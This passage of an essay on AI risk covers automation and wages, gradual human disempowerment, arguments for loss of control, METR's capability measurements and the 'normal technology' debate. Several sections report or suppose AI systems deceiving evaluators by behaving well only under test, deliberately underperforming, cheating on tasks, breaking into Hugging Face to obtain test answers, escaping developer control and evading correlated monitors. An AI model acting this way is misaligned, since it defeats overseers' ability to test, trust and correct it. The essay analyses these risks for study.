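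The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real town also needs farmland, fuel and metals, and its people might have to bid for them against the owners of data centres. Horses could not retreat to a world without tractors because they owned no pasture, and as their numbers fell, farmers and others put much of that land to other uses. Restrepo acknowledges this limit but replies that AI should also increase the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and land rents together would still rise, though the rents would go to people who own land.

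Even in Restrepo's model, workers as a group keep their old income while their share of total income shrinks towards zero. He estimates the computing power of a human brain at up to 10^18 operations a second, or about 10^28 for everyone alive, whereas computers might eventually reach 10^54. Individual workers can also do worse than the group. A person whose skills are still scarce may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when AI learns the last task that required those skills.

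Trammell and Korinek find that under full automation wages may rise or fall, depending on natural resources, the direction of technical change and whether doubling every input doubles output. They are more confident that labour's share of income would fall, which would make ownership more important than wages. Hanson pointed out in 2001 that people could grow rich while wages collapsed if they kept a constant share of the capital, and the economist Bryan Caplan agrees in *What the Future Holds*. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to end up much better off, living on investments and other income. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, which gives them an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound for people who have investments. People who live on wages and own nothing would depend on governments, charities or relatives if wages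 collapsed.

Owners of AI might also stop needing workers' savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models the point at which automation can pay for its own expansion, after which companies would not need to borrow from the workers they had replaced.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people would lose more than income. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

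A government that needs taxes, soldiers and educated workers has to keep its citizens fairly healthy and cooperative, and even dictators need some popular consent. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and machines did the policing and fighting, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. Strikes would achieve little if employers could replace the strikers immediately. Culture has a similar safeguard, since a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep spreading such a belief even if its human followers disappeared.

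Unlike a sudden loss of control, a gradual loss of human influence doesn't require an AI to rebel. A firm that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a ministry or army may face the same pressure. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying against laws that would protect workers.

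*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, compares this future to countries that rely on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't depend on their work. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state shares some of the oil money through public jobs and subsidies. But citizens of both countries have little say in government, so the comparison is better evidence that people can lose influence, or never gain it, while living comfortably.

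The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. It accepts that wages may disappear but asks why AI systems would end up owning anything. If people own the AI, all the income from it goes to people, though perhaps to very few of them. The likely result would then be an extreme concentration of power among investors, executives and officials. The critic considers it about ten times less likely than that outcome that everyone loses power while AI systems remain aligned, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. The people who run them could ask an honest AI whether they were about to lose control, then agree to stop. Because the danger is gradual, there would also be time to study it and respond.

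This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but it offers little reassurance to people outside the small group that would keep it. It also depends on aligned AI serving individual people. But companies and ministries use AI too, and a system that faithfully pursues a company's profits may harm the public and even the company's own shareholders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes an objection closer to Simon's, that in accounts like this one every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people interpret events, organise and fight back, and that even the expectation of advanced AI could set off major social conflict. Economists made much the same complaint about *The Limits to Growth*. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken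 as people become less necessary. The response Jedlička describes is also political, and a falling price would not produce it. Lower wages give people a reason to find other work, but they give employers no reason to protect the public's influence.

Voters could tax AI companies and share out the money. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a special type of corporation for AI agents, relies on this, noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines robots becoming legal persons and outnumbering human voters, but people would first have to pass laws giving robots the vote. Timing is a more immediate worry, and *Position* proposes that governments pass its tax while they still depend on workers and have a reason to look after them.

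### Jobs and wages so far

Researchers disagree even about the effect of earlier technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of American income as remarkably stable, at around 60 percent for over a century. *What is Work For?* (2026), from October, cites studies which found that earlier technical progress shifted part of labour's share of income to owners of capital.

Studies of AI itself have found small or uneven effects on workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Employment of more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady. AI may not explain all of the fall, because interest rates rose and technology firms cut hiring over the same period. In Denmark,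 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and found almost no effect on pay or hours.

These results are evidence of pressure on some young workers but not of a general fall in wages. Both studies came out before the much more capable models of 2026, so neither can measure those models' effect on employment. Better data would still leave the long-run question open, because in Hanson's model an economy in which AI does a tenth of the work has rising wages and plenty of jobs whether or not wages collapse later. A more useful sign would be whether people find new work at similar pay after AI takes over their main task, or keep moving into jobs that AI soon learns as well.

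Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* projects wages to 2030. In its most extreme scenario, the economy is 32 percent larger by then, and wages in occupations that mainly involve thinking are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without it. These figures come from a model, but even in the most extreme scenario wages stay far above subsistence.

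### Poverty, powerlessness and extinction

Low wages alone need not make anyone poor. A retired person with a good pension earns no wage and may live very well. People become poor if wages collapse and they have neither property nor help from the state. Whether they have either depends on tax laws and on who owns the machines.

Losing influence is a different harm. Kulveit and colleagues describe one version in which people are richer than today but no longer decide what the economy is for. In a harsher version, people cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy and suppliers stop maintaining the systems that deliver food.

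For extinction to follow, people would also have to lose their property or its value, governments would have to let them starve, and nobody with power could want to keep them alive, including the owners of AI, who need food themselves. Kulveit and colleagues call this plausible, but the economics of wages doesn't establish it. Even horses survived in the millions because enough people liked riding them, though they depended on their owners' goodwill.

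People have much more protection than horses as long as they keep their property and their votes. But they may need to defend both after strikes, taxes and military service have stopped giving them leverage. If a country discovers in 2030 that it has shared the gains from AI badly, it can still change course as long as its government depends on its citizens. Otherwise, they may have no way to make the government correct the mistake.

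## Loss of control: a hazard that can plan and cannot be undone

In a loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes, whereas people could lose their influence gradually even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Those who take the risk of losing control seriously think the comparison with failed famine forecasts does not hold, because a capable AI system could work against the people trying to control it, AI improves faster than institutions respond, and a large enough mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

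### The argument for extinction

The best-known version of the argument comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, and Nate Soares is its president. Their case has roughly five premises:

1. Unless somebody stops them, companies will build AI that is far better than people at planning, science and persuasion.
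2. Developers train such a system without directly choosing its goals, so it will end up pursuing something they did not intend.
3. Whatever it pursues, it will do better with more energy and materials, and without people who might switch it off.
4. In the conflict that follows, people will lose.
5. Nobody will get a second attempt.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's two writers see losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

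Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim about goals by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness that they now satisfy with sweeteners containing almost no energy. Training could similarly produce a system whose goals match the developer's during training but diverge from them later.

The claim about resources doesn't require malice. A builder who drains a marsh to put up houses kills frogs without meaning them any harm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker objects that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which humans got from natural selection and a machine would not. His objection is stronger against stories of power-hungry robots than against this argument. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they were apparently only trying to get the answers to a test.

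Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose by pointing to chess, where modern programs easily beat the best human players. But both sides in chess start with equal pieces, and even a superb program can lose to an amateur if it starts with too few. People start with control of the armies, power stations and data centres, so the outcome would depend on how much an AI system controlled, or could get people to hand over, before anyone tried to stop it.

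The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, extinction has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, the result is about 3 percent. The near-certainty in the book's title would require a probability of about 99 percent for each premise, which seems far too high for claims about systems that nobody has built. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of the book, also treats important parts of the case as open. But even 3 percent is above the 0 to 2 percent range that Jones used when he found that heavy spending on safety was usually worthwhile.

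### A signal that can be faked

An AI system might deceive the people assessing it. In commodity markets, by contrast, only people can hide a shortage or a glut, as the Tin Council did when it bought up surplus tin. Suppose a model has a goal its developers would not approve of, and can predict that they will retrain it if they notice. Behaving well until the tests are over would then serve that goal, whatever it is.

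Volkswagen's diesel cars are a rough precedent. The company's engineers wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, yet they passed their tests for years. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust while driving. People had planned that deception, and investigators could question them. An AI system might work out for itself that it was being tested, and its developers might not know.

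Concealment can make a good test worthless. Suppose 10 out of every 100 models have a dangerous fault, and a test catches 9 of the 10 without failing any sound model. Of the 91 that pass, 1 is dangerous, or about 1.1 percent. If the dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 4.5 of them on average, and 5.8 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If they always recognise it, all 100 pass and 10 percent are dangerous, the same as before the test, but the developers still believe the figure is 1.1 percent.

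Repeated testing could make this worse. If developers retrain every model that fails until it passes, some of the retrained models will be sound, but others may only have become better at recognising tests. Antibiotics have a similar effect when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones.

Evaluators already treat concealment as a practical problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked, before OpenAI released GPT-5, whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR used another AI to review the model's written reasoning, asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. The check provides fairly good evidence about GPT-5 but weak evidence about more capable models, because the method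 works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour. Researchers do have an advantage over investigators of human fraud, because they can examine the inside of a model and rerun it thousands of times in slightly different conditions.

If an AI system succeeded in hiding its faults, market signals would be misleading. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, but the faulty system would look like an excellent product. Customers would buy more of it, and its developer's profits would pay for a stronger successor.

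### How far a hazard grows before the response arrives

The importance of speed is easier to calculate. If a hazard doubles every d months and people need L months to respond, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d).

In the 1960s the world's population was on course to double in about 35 years. At that rate, farmers would have to feed about a fifth more people after a ten-year effort to breed better crops, and about half more after the 22 years between the start of the Mexican wheat programme and India's release of the new wheat. An AI capability that doubles every six months grows 16-fold during a two-year response, and two years would be quick for a major law. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

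METR publishes the most widely used measurements of how fast AI capabilities grow. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long human experts take to complete each of a large set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), versions of GPT-4 from 2023 have time horizons of less than 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has one of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

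The rate of doubling depends on the starting year, as the table shows for a two-year response to AI.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Response time | Growth before the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population in the 1960s | 35 years | 10 years | 1.2 times |
| AI time horizon, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 2 years | 13 times |
| AI time horizon, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 2 years | 48 times |
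| AI time horizon, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 2 years | about 300 times |

METR published these AI trends in January 2026. In November it released an update with much longer tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article puts the doubling time in the original plot at four months, close to the 131 days in the table. At that rate, a response would have to arrive within about 37 days to allow no more growth than occurred during the ten-year crop programme.

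The doubling time may be getting shorter, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up. If the 131-day doubling time fell by half, growth over two years would rise from 48-fold to about 2,300-fold.

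Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Anyone can look up the price of copper, but competition gives AI companies a reason to keep some of the clearest signs of acceleration secret.

### Why capability is not danger

Population was a reasonable proxy for the pressure on food supplies because feeding a fifth more people takes roughly a fifth more food. No similar rule connects the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete to the chance of losing control, so a time horizon 48 times longer doesn't make a system 48 times more dangerous.

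Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues more broadly that a benchmark can show which of two models is better but not how many times better. A small rise in score may reflect a huge gain in real ability, or the reverse.

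METR also warns against reading too much into the numbers. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve background knowledge, other people and goals that are hard to measure. The January task set was running out of difficult tasks, and METR had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but that a model's horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the 131-day rate, that error amounts to only about five months of progress.

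Work inside AI companies gives the strongest evidence that the chart overstates what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real horizons doubled every 131 days, they would reach today's extrapolated values in just under two years. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, societies will have much more time to respond than the table suggests.

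Danger may also arrive suddenly, even when capability grows smoothly. Suppose escaping a company's control takes the equivalent of 40 hours of expert work. A model with a 5-hour horizon will almost always fail, so its developers see little to worry about. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model might succeed half the time after three doublings, or about 13 months. The developers could use those months to make escaping take 400 hours of work, which would delay that point by a little over three more doublings, or about 14 months.

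### Trial and error needs survivors

Pinker is optimistic mainly because he thinks AI is engineered like any other technology. In *Enlightenment Now*, he writes that engineers develop it step by step, test it before use, and keep adjusting it to make it safer. The record of other technologies supports him. Flying, for example, became far safer over the twentieth century, largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the problems those studies revealed.

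But that process depended on each crash leaving most people alive to learn from it. Suppose a new type of boiler has a 32 percent chance of exploding in its first year, and engineers learn enough from each explosion to halve the risk. After five explosions, the risk is down to 1 percent. If the first explosion killed all the engineers, they could not make later boilers safer, so the only risk that mattered would be the original 32 percent.

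Engineers can also learn from small models, calculations and accidents that do limited damage. AI companies have had such accidents, and OpenAI tightened its rules for isolating and monitoring models after the break-ins of 2026. This is probably the best evidence for Pinker's view, because those failures were survivable but still serious enough to make a company change its behaviour.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that companies would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that companies don't always wait. In July 2025, for example, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler". After its owner briefly took it down and restored it, millions of people went on using it to check facts. The group wants to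 be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

Good behaviour in minor tasks may also be a poor guide to how an AI system will behave later. A bank can watch a new cashier handle small sums for a year, but a year of honesty is only limited evidence of what the cashier would do with a chance to take everything and never be caught. Developers face the same difficulty. They most need to know how a system would behave once it could escape, but they can safely test only systems that are too weak to do so.

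Most failures of control would still be recoverable, since people can shut down a data centre or withdraw a model. Nobody knows how many recoverable failures would come before an unrecoverable one, and the cornucopian argument depends heavily on that number.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed case that people will have time to adapt. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They separate inventing new AI methods, which can be very fast, from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy, and each stage has its own speed limits.

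Electricity illustrates the delay. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric motors had still done little to raise productivity. Factory owners gained much from the motors only after rearranging their buildings around production lines and changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions partly repeated what doctors already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most still relied on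 decades-old statistical methods.

They also argue that the risk depends on an AI system's power, not its intelligence. People can limit that power by monitoring and auditing the system and giving it access only to what it needs, even if they cannot make its goals match their own. AI Futures Project accepts that such controls would provide valuable time while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they would hold against a much more capable system. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which locks its doors and encrypts its messages but still has to worry about whether its own officers are working for the enemy.

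Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They also say that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because there is no group of similar past events to calculate them from. AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative, also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent.

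If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no past events are similar enough to AI catastrophe to tell us its probability, then we also cannot use the failure of Malthusian forecasts to show that the probability is low.

### How those forecasts look after 2026

The forecast of slow economic change has done fairly well. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, notes that American economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. METR's November update also fits the claim that the tasks easiest to score are a poor guide to complex work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

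Two of their other predictions are more doubtful. They expected AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are already close to the limit in both. AI Futures Project sees no reason to put the limit at human ability. In forecasting, researchers have improved on the best human performance more than once since the 1980s, first by identifying unusually accurate forecasters and later by finding better ways to combine many people's predictions. But the group concedes that forecasting may have little room left for improvement, so its argument makes that prediction less certain but doesn't show that it has failed.

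Individual people have also adopted AI faster than institutions. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. These figures show that a general-purpose tool can spread without anybody redesigning the workplace first. They don't refute the prediction that hospitals will be cautious, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot is not letting it treat the patient.

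Adoption by AI companies, governments and armies may matter more for loss of control than adoption by hospitals and factories. AI companies use their own newest models immediately, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this already speeds up their research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to come mainly from the use of AI, not its development, but the 2026 break-ins happened during testing. They exclude military AI from their analysis, and in May 2026 they acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system that escaped its developers could also cause harm without waiting for that adoption.

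### Defenders have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Since restrictions on powerful models delay their spread by only a few months, they want governments to use that time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. They point out that for years, automated tools that anyone could download have been finding software flaws faster than people can. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems being tested, and computer security improved.

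This is a serious reply to the calculation about speed, because that calculation treats the response time as fixed. If AI systems helped to cut a two-year response to one month, a capability with a 131-day doubling time would grow by a factor of only 1.2 in that time, the same as population during the ten-year crop programme. But repairing software flaws in 2026 showed that the slowest steps can be human ones. Passing laws, running drug trials and retraining staff would be even harder to compress into a month.

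The reply is weaker against loss of control, because the defenders' AI may have the same fault as the system it is supposed to stop. AI Futures Project accepts that defence might work if some systems are aligned and others are not. Suppose three AI monitors each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous action. All three will miss it once in 1,000 cases if they fail independently, but once in 10 if they are copies of one model with one shared weakness. Companies can reduce the danger by using monitors from different developers, although developers who train on similar text with similar methods may produce similar faults. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a deal instead of defending the countries that built them.

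### Does AI add to the ultimate resource?

AI seems to strengthen Julian Simon's argument that people are the "ultimate resource", because companies can copy a capable model far faster than parents and schools can raise an inventor. AI has already helped design phages for a resistant infection and find thousands of software flaws. If the problem is scarcity, many more minds should help solve it.

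Simon's argument depended on facts about people that he had little reason to question. People need food, clean air and a working society, so an inventor who makes the world uninhabitable also suffers. They need each other's labour and goods, so they usually gain more from trade than from theft. Power is spread among billions of people, so others can normally restrain someone who becomes dangerous. An AI system might need electricity and hardware but not breathable air, and might need human help only until it could manage without it.

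Simon allowed that war might prove his optimism wrong, and a conflict with an AI system that could plan would be more like a war than like the shortages he wrote about.

The number of minds also matters less when one failure can be fatal. Suppose AI adds a million researchers and 1 percent of them work against human interests. The other 990,000 will still help overcome shortages of resources such as copper, but the 10,000 might cause a catastrophe before anybody stops them. Simon expected a larger population to bring more variety and more rare talent, but if all million are copies of one model, they may share its mistakes.

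None of this rules out AI systems that care about human survival or reliably do what people ask. Such systems would add to Simon's resource and could help with alignment. For now, though, AI helps more with work that can be checked automatically. Developers can train a model on mathematics and programming by checking its answers this way, but judging a safety test takes expertise and time. METR's staff found no use for the tests AI had designed for them, while AI was probably already speeding up Anthropic's development of stronger models.
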